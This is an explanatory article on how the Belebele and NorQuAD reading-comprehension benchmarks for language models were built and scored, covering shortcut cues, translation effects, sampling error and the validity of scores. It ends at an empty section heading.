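# What Belebele, NorQuAD and other multilingual reading-comprehension tests measure

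## Reading-comprehension tests for language models

A reading-comprehension test pairs a passage with questions that a reader should be able to answer from it. Researchers give these tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict words from very large collections of writing. A script gives the model the passage and the question, then compares its reply with the reference answer stored in the dataset. The score summarises how often, or how closely, the two agree.

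*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) lists four forms that an answer can take: a choice among options, a stretch of words from the passage (span extraction), a word that fills a gap, or free text. Belebele, a test in 122 language variants, uses multiple-choice questions, and NorQuAD, a Norwegian test, uses span extraction. Researchers treat scores on both as evidence of how well a model understands a language. But a model can also answer correctly by matching words or recalling a fact, and it can lose marks on a passage it understood because its reply had the wrong form. Researchers therefore need to find out how much of a score comes from understanding.

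### One item in two formats

Take an invented passage:

> The ferry between Vik and Solnes stopped running in March, when ice damaged its rudder. A shipyard finished the repair in May. In between, a bus carried passengers round the fjord, a trip of two hours instead of twenty minutes.

The question is how passengers got from Vik to Solnes in April. A multiple-choice version might have four options: by ferry, by bus, on foot over the ice, or by car. The bus is correct, and the other three are distractors, meaning wrong options. The passage doesn't mention April, so the reader has to place it between March and May, and a reader who skips that step may wrongly choose the ferry. The car is a poor distractor because the passage never mentions one, so a solver who only checks which options appear in the text can rule it out and guess among the other three.

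In span extraction, the model gets no answer options and has to return words from the passage. If the reference answer is "a bus", a human reader would find "bus" or "a bus carried passengers round the fjord" just as good, but neither is identical to the reference. Multiple choice avoids disputes about where an answer begins and ends by fixing the wording in advance. However, it shows the model the right answer among the wrong ones, so lucky guesses, which are rare in span extraction, become more common.

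Scoring extracted answers is harder across languages, which is why Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) chose multiple-choice questions in *The BELEBELE Benchmark*. They judged span extraction too sensitive to differences in how languages build words. For example, if the reference answer is "in Hungary", the English reply "Hungary" shares one word with it and can earn partial credit. Finnish expresses "in" with a noun ending, so "Unkari" (Hungary) and "Unkarissa" (in Hungary) have no whole word in common, and the same error earns nothing.

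In one Belebele item, test-takers must identify what increases because insects can fold back their wings. The passage connects this ability only with places to hide, but it also mentions food, mates and flying, which all appear in the wrong answer choices.

### Belebele and NorQuAD

Belebele is a parallel dataset. It has the same 900 questions on 488 short passages in every language, translated from English by people, so a researcher can compare a model's score in Khmer with its score in Portuguese. NorQuAD has no counterpart in other languages. Two students wrote its 4,752 question-answer pairs directly in Norwegian (Ivanova, Andreassen and colleagues, 2023, *NorQuAD*), so researchers can use its scores to compare models in Norwegian, but the scores don't directly measure performance in any other language.

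NorQuAD scores often come from larger suites that run many tests on each model. *NorEval* (Mikhailov, Enstad and colleagues, 2025) combines 24 Norwegian datasets and uses Belebele and NorQuAD as its two measures of reading comprehension. EuroEval, called ScandEval when it covered only Scandinavian languages, also uses NorQuAD.

The suites do not always run a dataset in its original form. The dataset card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, lists 472 questions in NorQuAD's test set. *Encoder vs Decoder* (Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp, 2024), which describes the method behind EuroEval, uses a resized test set of 2,048. That is more than the original test and validation sets combined, so many of the questions must come from the original training set. Two published NorQuAD scores may therefore be based on largely different questions.

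### Accuracy, exact match and token F1

For multiple-choice questions the usual score is accuracy:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions

Random guessing among four options gives an expected accuracy of 25%, the chance level. Accuracy just above that figure means very little. Llama 1, an early open model from Meta, averaged 27.7% on Belebele in its smallest version, which is 2.7 points better than a die with four sides. The NorEval dashboard, which publishes current results from that suite, offers a rescaling that makes this visible:

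rescaled score = (score − chance level) ÷ (100 − chance level) × 100

If scores are rescaled so that chance (25%) becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 100, Llama 1's 27.7 becomes 3.6. Bandarkar and colleagues note that a model can score below 25% when it has to write out its choice, since the scoring script may not recognize its reply as any of the options.

Span extraction has no fixed options and, in practice, two scores. Exact match is the share of replies identical to the reference answer, punctuation aside. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. For each question it combines precision, the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the reply:

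precision = shared words ÷ words in the reply

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A reply that shares no word with the reference answer gets 0, and the test score is the average over all questions.

Ivanova and colleagues report an example in which their two annotators, both native speakers, gave different answers to the question of what Miklós Horthy worked as until 1944. One answered "som statsoverhode i ungarn" (as head of state in Hungary), and the other left out "som" (as). Both had read the passage correctly and agreed on the fact, but if the longer answer is the reference, the shorter one gets an exact-match score of 0 because it is not identical. All three of its words occur in the reference answer, so precision is 1. It supplies three of the reference answer's four words, so recall is 0.75. F1 is therefore 2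 × 1 × 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 0.86.

Token F1 softens this but has its own blind spot, because it counts words and ignores what they mean. If the reference answer is "15 August 1769" and the reply is "15 August 1796", two of three words agree and the false date earns 0.67. In the ferry example, "They took a bus round the fjord" is true and earns only 0.44, since five of its seven words are surplus. Chat models are prone to such surplus. Nielsen and colleagues found that many replies opened with a phrase like "The answer is", and that changing the cue in the prompt from "Answer" to "Answer in max 3 words" brought a drastic improvement. Presumably the models read the passages no better after the change. (A model that kept strictly to three words could also never match the four-word answer about Horthy.)

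### Sampling error

A test contains some questions and not others, and a different selection would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that someone could have written. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. (The formula is for answers that are simply right or wrong. Miller points out that it tends to overstate the error of scores with partial credit, such as F1.)

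A score of 80% on Belebele's 900 questions has a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6 points either way. An exact-match score of 70% on NorQuAD is uncertain by about 4 points with the original 472 test questions and by about 2 points with the 2,048 that EuroEval uses. Human baselines, the scores people get on the same tests, usually come from far fewer questions. Mikhailov and colleagues had volunteers answer 50 Belebele questions, and a score of 90% on that many has an interval of about 8 points either way.

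These figures are based on the assumption that every question is an independent draw. That assumption doesn't hold for Belebele, because 412 of its passages have two questions and only 76 have one, and a model that misreads a passage may well get both wrong. In the worst case, where a model always gets both questions on a passage right or both wrong, the margin of error grows from 2.6 points to 3.6. The real margin is probably closer to 2.6. On English reading tests, Miller found that correcting for questions that share a passage increased the standard error by 10% for a test with about three questions per passage and tripled it for one with about sixteen.

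Comparing two models combines the uncertainty of both scores. If one model scores 80% on Belebele and another 82%, and the two results are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 points, nearly twice the gap. But both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so Miller recommends working from the question-by-question differences, which cancels the shared uncertainty. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers, the margin falls to about 2.6 points, which is still more than the gap. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for such calculations, a two-point difference is often within the noise even on a few thousand questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical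 tests to compare results.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models

Researchers can prepare a language model for a test by fine-tuning or prompting it. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the task, which changes the model. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and puts the task into the input, as an instruction, a few solved examples, or both.

Ivanova and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 80% of NorQuAD and tested them on 10%. Belebele has no training portion, so Bandarkar and colleagues fine-tuned one group of models on other English multiple-choice datasets, prompted a second group with five solved English examples, and gave a third group only an instruction to reply with the letter of the right option. EuroEval ranks fine-tuned and prompted models together. It fine-tunes smaller encoder models, which are built to analyse text rather than write it, on about a thousand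 examples, and gives text-generating models two solved NorQuAD items in the prompt.

The difference between fine-tuning and prompting matters most where scoring is strict. A model fine-tuned on 3,808 question-answer pairs by the same two annotators can learn whether they tend to include a word like "som", while a prompted model has only two examples to learn from. Some of a fine-tuned model's advantage in exact match may therefore come from having learned the annotators' habits.

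The published comparisons do not isolate this effect. *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) tested six models on span extraction in 261 languages. Two fine-tuned encoders averaged a token F1 of 20 and 24, and four prompted models averaged between 47 and 56, but the prompted models were at least fourteen times larger. Nielsen and colleagues found that text-generating models did notably well at answering questions about a passage and notably badly at judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Averaged over four kinds of task, fine-tuned encoders beat GPT-4 in several languages, including Norwegian. A model that ranks high on a reading test may therefore not rank high on other tests of the same language.

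### What has to hold for a score to reflect understanding

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A good score is evidence of that ability when construct validity is high, but Bean and colleagues warn that the score may be irrelevant or even misleading when validity is low.

More questions do not help here. They shrink the sampling error and leave untouched any flaw that runs through the whole test. Of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53% offered some evidence that their test was valid. For reading comprehension, where the claimed ability is understanding a written language, such evidence has to support five conditions:

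- The passage is needed. Ivanova and colleagues use "Where was Napoleon born?" as an example of a question, and a model that has met the fact in training can answer it with the passage deleted. Its score then measures background knowledge. An input ablation, which withholds the passage, the question or both, shows how much of a score survives.
- Surface cues do not suffice. Ho and colleagues define shortcuts as statistical patterns in the data that let a model score highly without acquiring all the intended knowledge. They give an example from SQuAD, the English span-extraction test on which NorQuAD is modelled. The question asks what one must find to tell a normal fault in rock from a thrust fault, and the passage has a sentence that uses nearly the same words, with "the key bed" in the place of the missing answer. Someone who knew no geology and little English could line up the two and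 copy out the gap.
- The test format is not the obstacle. A model may understand the passage and still fail to reply with a single letter, or reply in a full sentence where the reference answer has two words. Bean and colleagues advise testing such formatting skills separately and allowing retries. Without that, a low score is ambiguous.
- Items are equivalent across languages. A parallel dataset aims at this, but a mistranslated option can make a question unanswerable in one language only, and translationese, the unnatural wording that marks a text as a translation, can make it harder or easier. Bandarkar and colleagues themselves warn that accuracy in other languages may not be directly comparable to accuracy in English.
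- The human level is known. An exact match of 75% looks mediocre until one learns how often two fluent readers pick the same words, and the Horthy example suggests that they often will not. The comparison also needs people who answered the same questions in the same language, under conditions that someone wrote down.

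## How Belebele's questions were written, filtered and translated

Bandarkar and colleagues took all of Belebele's passages, in 122 language variants, from FLORES-200, a machine translation test set of English sentences with human translations into about 200 languages. A language service provider, a company that supplies translators and annotators, wrote multiple-choice questions about the English passages. The researchers filtered the questions with automatic checks, and translators then put the remaining ones into the other languages.

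Belebele's 122 variants cover 115 languages in 29 scripts. Seven of the languages appear in two scripts each (Hindi, for instance, in Devanagari and Latin). Each variant has the same 900 questions, so only 900 of the 109,800 items were written independently. If a flaw in an English question survives translation, it appears in every variant.

### Where the passages come from

The English text in FLORES comes from three sister projects of Wikipedia. According to *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), which describes the earlier version in 101 languages, a third of the sentences are from Wikinews, a third from Wikijunior (non-fiction for children up to 12) and a third from the travel guide WikiVoyage. The compilers drew articles at random and picked one paragraph from each by hand, usually three to five consecutive sentences from the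 beginning, middle or end.

Belebele's passages are therefore short. In English they average 79 words and about four sentences, while questions average 13 words and answer options four words. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model could follow an argument over several pages. The passages from children's science books and travel guides consist largely of lasting general facts, many of which may have appeared in a model's training data. Local news events are less likely to have appeared there.

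### Multiple choice without chains of reasoning

Bandarkar and colleagues chose multiple choice partly because of the problem of word endings. They also considered yes/no questions, and questions about whether a statement follows from a text, easier to answer from knowledge a model already has. With four options, a writer can build the question around something the passage states explicitly.

They also told the company to avoid questions that require readers to combine several facts or apply common sense. A wrong answer should indicate trouble with the language, but if the question also requires a difficult inference, the error could come from either. The ferry question in the previous section, where the reader has to place April between March and May, probably requires more inference than Belebele's guidelines allowed.

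The drawback of this choice is that if the answer is stated outright in a four-sentence passage, finding it is close to a text search, which a word-matching program does well. The difficulty then has to come from the distractors, so Bandarkar and colleagues put the most weight on wrong options that are neither obviously wrong nor possibly correct.

### Rules for the writers

The writing took five rounds. In each one the researchers read a sample of the questions, ran automatic checks on all of them and sent comments back to the company. They also explained to the writers how a machine-learning model approaches such questions differently from a person, and felt that this improved the questions substantially. Every rule came with a good and a bad example. The published, abridged guidelines contain eight rules, and five of them are directed at shortcuts:

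- All or most of the options should be plausible enough that the reader has to read and understand the whole passage.
- If the right option repeats the passage word for word, some of the wrong ones should as well. Otherwise a reader can skim for the only option that occurs in the text.
- Some right answers should copy the passage and others should reword it, in a rough balance.
- Writers should put the question in their own words and not paste in whole phrases from the passage.
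- Nobody should be able to answer without the passage, and the passage alone should be enough.

The remaining rules prevent disputes about the right answer. They require specific questions and forbid double negatives, vague qualifiers such as "very", and questions that depend on an extreme such as "the most", whose answers may also go out of date.

The hardest of these rules for a writer to follow is that answering the question must require the passage. Someone who has just read that insects hide in small spaces can't easily judge what a person who hasn't read it would guess. The guidelines recommend adding "According to the passage" where a question might be ambiguous. This makes the passage's answer the correct one when the passage conflicts with outside facts, but a model that learned the fact in training can still answer correctly without the passage.

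### The insect-wings item

The item about insects' wings shows what the rules achieve. Bandarkar and colleagues print it in full, with two questions. Slightly condensed, its five sentences are:

1. Insects were the first animals to fly.
2. Their ability to fly helped them get away from enemies and made it more efficient to find food and mates.
3. Most insects can fold their wings back along the body.
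4. This gives them more small places where they can hide from predators.
5. Today only dragonflies and mayflies cannot fold their wings back.

The first question is what an insect's "ability to fold their wings back" increases. A solver that knows no English and only compares words would see the options like this:

| Option | Words it shares with the passage | What a reader has to notice |
|---|---|---|
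| Food supply | "food" | Sentence 2 connects food with flying, and the question is about folding |
| Hiding spaces (correct) | none | Sentence 4 says "places" and "hide" |
| Finding mates | "mates" | Sentence 2 connects mates with flying, too |
| Flight speed | none | No sentence mentions speed |

For a solver that picks the option with the most shared words, food and mates are tied, and both are wrong. If it also treats "find" and "finding" as the same word, it picks mates. Someone who remembers only that the passage was about flying might choose "flight speed".

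Searching the passage for the question's wording does not help much either. The phrase "fold their wings back" occurs word for word in sentence 3, despite the rule against copying phrases, but that sentence contains none of the options. Searching for "ability to" leads to sentence 2, which contains the two tempting wrong answers. The reader has to go on to sentence 4, understand that "This" refers to the folding, and recognise hiding spaces as places to hide. Bandarkar and colleagues point out that ruling out the other options requires understanding three sentences.

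However, a person who knows a little about insects would probably choose the hiding spaces without reading the passage. An insect with its wings folded is narrower and fits into cracks, and it isn't flying, so speed is an unlikely answer. The distractors are well made, but the item still arguably breaks the rule that nobody should be able to answer it without reading.

### Six features for every item

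The researchers checked all the questions automatically by computing six features for each one. Five measure lexical overlap, the runs of one to four words that two texts share, and the sixth measures length. Each feature compares the right option with the wrong ones, because a cue only helps a guesser if it separates the two.

| What the feature compares | Shortcut it would expose | Result for the first insect question |
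|---|---|---|
| Overlap of each option with the passage | Choose the option that occurs in the text | Only two wrong options share a word with it |
| Overlap of each option with the question | Choose the option nearly contained in the question | No overlap |
| Whether the passage sentence that resembles the question also contains the option | Find the matching sentence and copy from it | The closest match, sentence 3, contains no option |
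| How often an option shares any words with the question | Choose the option that echoes the question | No overlap |
| Overlap of the options with one another | Narrow the choice to options that resemble each other | No overlap |
| Number of characters and words | Choose the longest or shortest option | Two words each, 11 to 13 characters |

In this item the correct option overlaps less with the passage than two of the wrong options do. If every item were built that way, a guesser could do well by always choosing the option with the least overlap. The rule about mixing copied and reworded answers helps prevent this, and the researchers also compared right and wrong options across the whole collection to check for such patterns.

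The idea for these features comes from *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022), which studied how question writers save effort. The researchers had 73 crowd workers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They recorded working time, keystrokes, whether the writer entered the correct answer first, and how much text the questions copied. Workers who showed the strongest signs of taking shortcuts wrote questions that simple models solved more easily. This link was much clearer in averages over each writer's questions than in individual questions. Belebele's six features cover only the finished text, and Bandarkar and colleagues report no figures by writer, so a single writer's habits could be harder to see.

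### What the filter achieved

In the final round, the researchers removed the questions that failed these checks, about 20% of the total. They then ran a t-test on the features to compare right and wrong options. A t-test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap between two averages at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The p-value was 0.81 for Belebele and below 0.01 for MCTest, an English reading test from 2013, so the t-test detected a difference between right and wrong options in MCTest but not in Belebele.

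The result for Belebele is good but weaker than it may sound, because the researchers had just removed the items that did badly on these same features. A high p-value therefore mainly confirms that the filter worked. A usable pattern can also remain when two averages are equal. The second insect question, for example, asks which of four things the passage does *not* mention as affected by flying: reproduction, life span, food gathering or efficiency. In a question of this type the right option tends to have little overlap with the passage, while in an ordinary question it may have a lot, so the difference can vanish when both types are averaged. A solver that detected the word "not" and looked for the options missing from the text could rule out food gathering and efficiency ("efficiently" is in the passage) and would have a 50% chance between the other two.

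The researchers also trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted clues, to answer the questions. Its best result was 28% on Belebele, compared with 44% on MCTest. On Belebele's 900 questions, 28% is 252 correct answers, while random guessing would give 225 on average. The difference is about two standard errors, and the true advantage may be smaller because 28% was the model's best result. The 2023 version of the paper says the model used only the low-level features, while the version published in 2024 says it used bags of words (the words of a text without their order). Both versions report the same scores, and neither kind of input captures much of a sentence's meaning.

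The MCTest comparison shows that the method can find a problem when there is one. For Belebele, the evidence supports the claim that a program gains almost no advantage by counting words, matching phrases or comparing lengths. Bandarkar and colleagues go somewhat further and write that the questions "deliberately punish biased models". They are probably right about biases this simple.

### What a stronger model could still use

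The Belebele paper doesn't report testing a strong model without the passages. This is the most important gap in the record of how the test was made, because the six features describe form and reveal little about whether a question can be answered from general knowledge. For example, the question about folded wings has almost no lexical cues but can still be guessed without the passage.

Malaviya and colleagues show how much a word-based check can miss. A lexical-overlap model scored 42.27% on their own questions, where chance is 25%. RoBERTa-Large, a much more capable model that they had trained on other reading questions, scored 42.44% without the passage and 59.49% without the question. This happened even though they had told their writers that neither the passage nor the question alone should be enough to find the answer. Their questions had not gone through a filter like Belebele's,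 and Belebele might well do better in the same experiment, but we can't tell how much better from a bag-of-words model's score of 28%.

A filter built from weak models can also leave in the cues that those models miss. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give the example of SWAG, a multiple-choice test whose makers selected wrong answers that fooled a group of simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger model released later, solved it easily, though some of its success may have been real skill because it was given the whole item. To show the problem more cleanly, Feng and colleagues altered a dataset of sentence pairs by hiding a code word in each sentence, so that the two code words together gave away the label. A model given only one sentence of each pair can do no better than guess, so the dataset passes the usual check, but a model given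 both can be right every time without understanding either.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the unaltered data, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised the score to 74.6%, although that noun looks useless to a person. Belebele's third feature, which looks for the right option in the sentence that resembles the question, examines one such combination of parts, but nobody can list every combination in advance.

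Current models are also much better at guessing answers than the ones in these studies. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that language models given only the answer options, without the question or passage, significantly beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases, and that larger models tended to do better. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), every model scored above chance from the options alone on three widely used tests, ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA. Those tests mostly cover science facts and common sense, so the scores can't be carried over to Belebele. But they suggest that passing a filter based on counting words is weak evidence that a question can't be guessed.

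The previous section's first condition was that readers need the passage to answer the question. Belebele's writers had a rule requiring this, but the check on it could catch only crude violations. The second condition was that surface cues are not enough to find the answer. The construction record provides good evidence that simple word-matching is not enough, but little evidence about subtler cues.

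### Translation into the other variants

Translators worked from the English questions and answer options, with the existing FLORES translation of the passage in front of them. A second annotator proofread and edited their work. The passages had gone through quality control years earlier. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024) reports that, for the 101-language version of FLORES, reviewers graded a 20% sample of the translations, and a language needed a quality score of 90 out of 100.

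Because the passages were fixed, the translators had to follow their wording even where they disagreed with it. In a Hungarian example from the guidelines, the translated passage uses the name "Jesus" instead of the usual Hungarian "Jézus", so the translators had to write "Jesus" in the questions too. If the questions had used "Jézus", Hungarian readers would have had to work out that the two spellings meant the same person, a small extra step that English readers don't face. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that this forced alignment may increase translationese, but accept it to keep difficulty equal across languages. They also left the errors that translators found in the FLORES passages uncorrected.

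Five of Belebele's variants are Hindi, Bengali, Urdu, Nepali and Sinhala written in Latin letters, as people often write them online. FLORES doesn't include these versions, so annotators converted the passages from the native scripts with the help of a transliteration program.

Translation can weaken some distractors, because words that match in one language may not match in another. The reported overlap checks cover the 900 questions as a single set, with no separate results for the translations. In the English insect item, "food" appears in both the passage and a wrong option. The Portuguese passage uses "alimento" and the option uses "comida", so the match is lost. The option about mates shares two words with the passage in Portuguese ("encontrar" and "parceiros") but only "mates" in English. Both options are wrong, so this item still works, but in another item such changes could remove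 the only tempting distractor or make the right answer stand out.

The same illustration, which shows the item in English, Tigrinya, Khmer and Portuguese, contains a mistake. In the 2023 version of the paper, the second Khmer question, which should be about insects, asks what damage the former Australian government expected from ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. The four options below it are still about reproduction, life span, food and efficiency. The mix-up may have happened when someone laid out the figure. If it is also in the Khmer data, readers of Khmer could answer that question only by luck.

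## NorQuAD and other tests that ask for a span of text

The two students who made NorQuAD worked in Norwegian from the start, so translation could not distort their questions as it can in Belebele. Like Belebele's makers, they still had to deal with copied wording, because someone who writes a question with the passage on the screen tends to reuse its words, which makes word matching easy. Span extraction has no distractors to mislead a reader who matches words, so the difficulty has to come from the wording of the question and the rest of the passage.

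### How the students wrote the questions

Ivanova and colleagues drew 872 articles from Norwegian Wikipedia and 1,000 from a collection of newspaper texts from 2019. They used only the introductions of the Wikipedia articles and required at least 300 words per passage, about four times the length of an average Belebele passage. Two students, both native speakers taking a master's degree in language technology, wrote 2,354 questions on 353 of the Wikipedia passages and 2,398 on 403 of the news passages, a little over six per passage.

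All of NorQuAD is in Bokmål, the more common of the two official written standards of Norwegian. Mikhailov, Mæhlum and colleagues (2025) wrote questions in both standards for *A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian* and found that most of the models they tested did better in Bokmål than in Nynorsk. A NorQuAD score may therefore overstate how well a model handles Norwegian as a whole.

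The students had instructions not to copy phrases from the passage and, where possible, to reword in one of four ways. The examples are based on a passage about Mark Chapman assassinating John Lennon on December 8, 1980.

| Kind of rewording | Example question | What the solver has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Who assassinated John Lennon? | Who did what to whom, since the passage has a passive sentence |
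| Synonym | Who murdered John Lennon? | That "murdered" and "assassinated" describe the same act |
| Inference | When did John Lennon die? | That he died on the day of the attack |
| Several sentences | Who wrote "All you need is love"? | That "He" in one sentence means the Lennon of the sentence before |

These rules make a question harder to answer by matching words, but they still leave many words to match. "John Lennon" is hard to paraphrase, so a solver that looks only for that name still finds the right sentence in three of the four examples. It then needs little more than the question word to choose between Chapman and the date. The rules also apply only "if possible", and the NorQuAD paper reports no measurement of lexical overlap like the automatic checks on Belebele, so how well the students followed the rules is unknown.

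The students had to mark the shortest span that answers the question and still sounds natural as a reply. If the passage has "in 1940", the answer to "When was Lennon born?" is "in 1940" and not "1940". Answers consist of whole words, never part of a compound or a word without its ending, and the right answer should occur only once in the passage. Shortness and naturalness can conflict, as in the earlier example of the two answers about Miklós Horthy, but NorQuAD stores only one reference answer per question.

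A model scores lower when each question has only one reference answer. Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *MLQA* using SQuAD, whose test questions come with several reference answers. When they kept only one of them, the token F1 of BERT-Large, an English model, fell from 91.0 to 84.8 and its exact match from 80.8% to 72.9%, although the model's replies were the same. NorQuAD's single reference answers therefore put Norwegian at a disadvantage of several points when its scores are compared with published SQuAD scores. Ivanova and colleagues suggest collecting more answers to improve the dataset.

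Every NorQuAD question also has an answer in its passage, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can detect when a text leaves a question open, as careful readers often do. A model can always guess the most likely span, because abstaining would never score higher.

### Question words

The students aimed for variety, and the counts are fairly even:

| Question word | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
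| hva (what) | 890 | 18.7% |
| hvor (where, or how many/how old) | 885 | 18.6% |
| når (when) | 766 | 16.1% |
| hvem (who) | 743 | 15.6% |
| hvilke (which) | 671 | 14.1% |
| hvordan (how) | 468 | 9.8% |
| hvorfor (why) | 326 | 6.9% |

"How" and "why" questions are rarer because, as Ivanova and colleagues explain, descriptive prose seldom contains a stretch of words that answers them. This is a limit of span extraction in general. A reader may understand why something happened from hints spread over three paragraphs, but a span-extraction test can include that question only if the passage states the reason in one place.

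### Model results from 2023

Ivanova and colleagues fine-tuned four encoder models, which answer by marking where in the passage the answer begins and ends. Two of them, NorBERT2 and NB-BERT, are Norwegian models, while mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa cover about a hundred languages each. The researchers did this separately for the Wikipedia questions, the news questions and the whole set, five times each with different random starting points. The table gives average token F1:

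| Model | Wikipedia | News | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorBERT2 | 71.9 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| NB-BERT | 74.2 | 79.2 | 81.3 |
| mBERT | 71.2 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 70.0 | 75.6 | 78.4 |
| NB-BERT, trained first on German questions | 78.5 | 80.8 | 80.8 |

All the models scored lower than the students, who scored about 91 on each other's questions. The models did better on the whole set than on either part, presumably because they had twice as many questions to learn from.

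Scores were lower on the Wikipedia questions than on the news questions, possibly in part because the students wrote the Wikipedia questions first, while they were still learning the job. NB-BERT scored 67.7 on the earlier half of the Wikipedia test questions and 80.4 on the later half. That gap is more than twice the difference between the best and worst of the four models on the whole set. But each half has only 117 questions, and the gap in exact match (55% against 66%) is about as large as its 95% margin of error, so chance could account for much of the difference. The students also scored higher on the later questions, which makes it more likely that the questions did improve.

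Newer evaluations such as *NorEval* give the same passages and questions to a text-generating model, which writes out an answer. The model can use words that aren't in the passage, so it can make errors of form that an encoder selecting a span cannot.

### The named-entity conjecture

Ivanova and colleagues suspected that much of the performance on tests like SQuAD depends on finding the right named entity (the name of a particular person, place or organisation). They thought this skill was less language-specific than other reading skills. If they are right, a good NorQuAD score is weaker evidence that a model understands Norwegian than it appears to be.

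The argument starts from the question words. The paper reports that about 51% of the questions ask what, where or who, and such questions often have a name as the answer. That figure is rough, because the paper's table gives 53% for the three words, and the share falls to 48% without the 214 "where" questions that actually ask "how many". Many "what" questions also have answers that aren't names, such as one that asks what a kind of drum is made of, and the paper gives no count of the answers that are names. A broader version of the idea seems easier to defend, since "hvor", "når" and "hvem" together make up half of the questions and almost always ask for a place, a number, a date or a person. In each case the question word narrows the search to a few candidates.

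To test the conjecture, the researchers fine-tuned NB-BERT on GermanQuAD, a set of 13,722 German question-answer pairs, and then on the Norwegian pairs. F1 rose from 74.2 to 78.5 on the Wikipedia part and by less than two points on news, but fell from 81.3 to 80.8 on the whole set. The researchers concluded that training on German first helps when Norwegian examples are scarce, but that with enough of them the models reach similar scores either way. They also took the small gap between the multilingual and the Norwegian models as evidence that named entities are important.

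These results fit the conjecture, but they fit other explanations at least as well:

- German practice teaches the format. A model that has seen thousands of German items has learned to return a short span and roughly where to cut it, and GermanQuAD has similar annotation rules. That would help with "why" questions as much as with "who".
- The researchers chose German partly because it resembles Norwegian. To show that the skill depends little on the language, they would have needed an unrelated one. A Korean dataset of more than 70,000 pairs existed, and a similar gain from Korean would have been much more telling.
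- The multilingual models had Norwegian in their training data, too, and they then went through the same Norwegian fine-tuning. That they came close to NorBERT2 suggests that they know Norwegian about as well. It doesn't suggest that Norwegian is unnecessary.
- The gain itself may be partly luck. The Wikipedia test part has 234 questions, and the rise in exact match from 59.7% to 65.2% amounts to about 13 of them. If the two models' answers correlate at 0.5, the 95% margin is about 6 points either way.

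The paper doesn't report the gain by type of answer, which would have been the most direct check. If German practice works through names, scores should rise on questions with a name as the answer and not on the others.

Another Norwegian experiment bears on the conjecture in a different way. Charpentier, Wold and colleagues (2023), in *BRENT*, continued training NorBERT2 on Wikipedia sentences with some words hidden, mostly names and dates. A search component supplied other Wikipedia passages that might contain the missing words, so the model could learn to look them up. The researchers then removed the search component and fine-tuned the model on NorQuAD. Its F1 on the whole set was 80.0, compared with 77.9 for the original NorBERT2 and 77.1 for a control model trained to fill in the hidden words without the extra passages. On a separate task, marking all the names in a text, it scored 87.7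 and the original scored 88.1.

The model improved on NorQuAD without getting better at recognizing names. This is evidence against the simplest form of the conjecture, that doing well on NorQuAD is mostly a matter of recognizing names. A narrower form could still be true, in which the main skill is picking out the person the question is about when a passage names several people. Filling gaps from a supplied text would be good practice for that. But picking the right person takes at least some reading of the sentences around the names.

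Lewis and colleagues offer the best evidence that questions answered by names are easy. They trained a multilingual model, XLM, only on English SQuAD questions and tested it in seven languages. In all seven, it did better when the answer contained a name, a date or a number, and the difference was largest in German. "When" questions were the easiest in every language. "Where" questions, however, were harder than average in Spanish, German, Chinese and Hindi, although their answers should typically be place names. The overall scores are also evidence against treating the skill as independent of language, since the same model reached an F1 of 74.9 in English, 68.0 in Spanish and 48.8 in Hindi.

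The evidence supports the claim that questions about names and dates are easier than others, and that some of the skill carries over between related languages. The stronger claim that a model could get most of its NorQuAD score while knowing little Norwegian is still a guess.

### Sixty errors

Ivanova and colleagues also read 60 wrong answers from NB-BERT. In 57% of them, the answer overlapped with the reference answer. In 85%, it was a well-formed phrase that made sense as a reply but was factually wrong. In 13%, it was a good answer, but the annotator had marked a different one.

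In some of the 85% group's errors, the model gave the right type of answer but the wrong one, such as the wrong person. In others, even the type was wrong, such as a number in reply to a question about a person. The paper doesn't report how many errors were of each kind. Only the first kind bears on the conjecture, because it shows that the model could identify the type of answer needed but not which candidate the sentence was about.

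The percentages overlap, and the overlap is informative. If 57% of the answers shared words with the reference and 85% were factually wrong, then at least 42% were both, which makes some 25 of the 60. Token F1 gives partial credit to all of these. On the other hand, exact match gives nothing to the 13% that were acceptable. NB-BERT failed to match the reference on about 30% of the test questions, so if the sample is representative, a fair marker would raise its exact match by about four points, to nearly 74%. (With 60 errors, the 13% could easily be 5% or 22%.)

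Lewis and colleagues analysed XLM in a similar way and got broadly similar results. Of the answers that did not match the reference, 49% partly overlapped with it, 39% were completely wrong, 7% were acceptable but shared no words with it, and 5% came from annotation errors.

### Four other ways to limit copied wording

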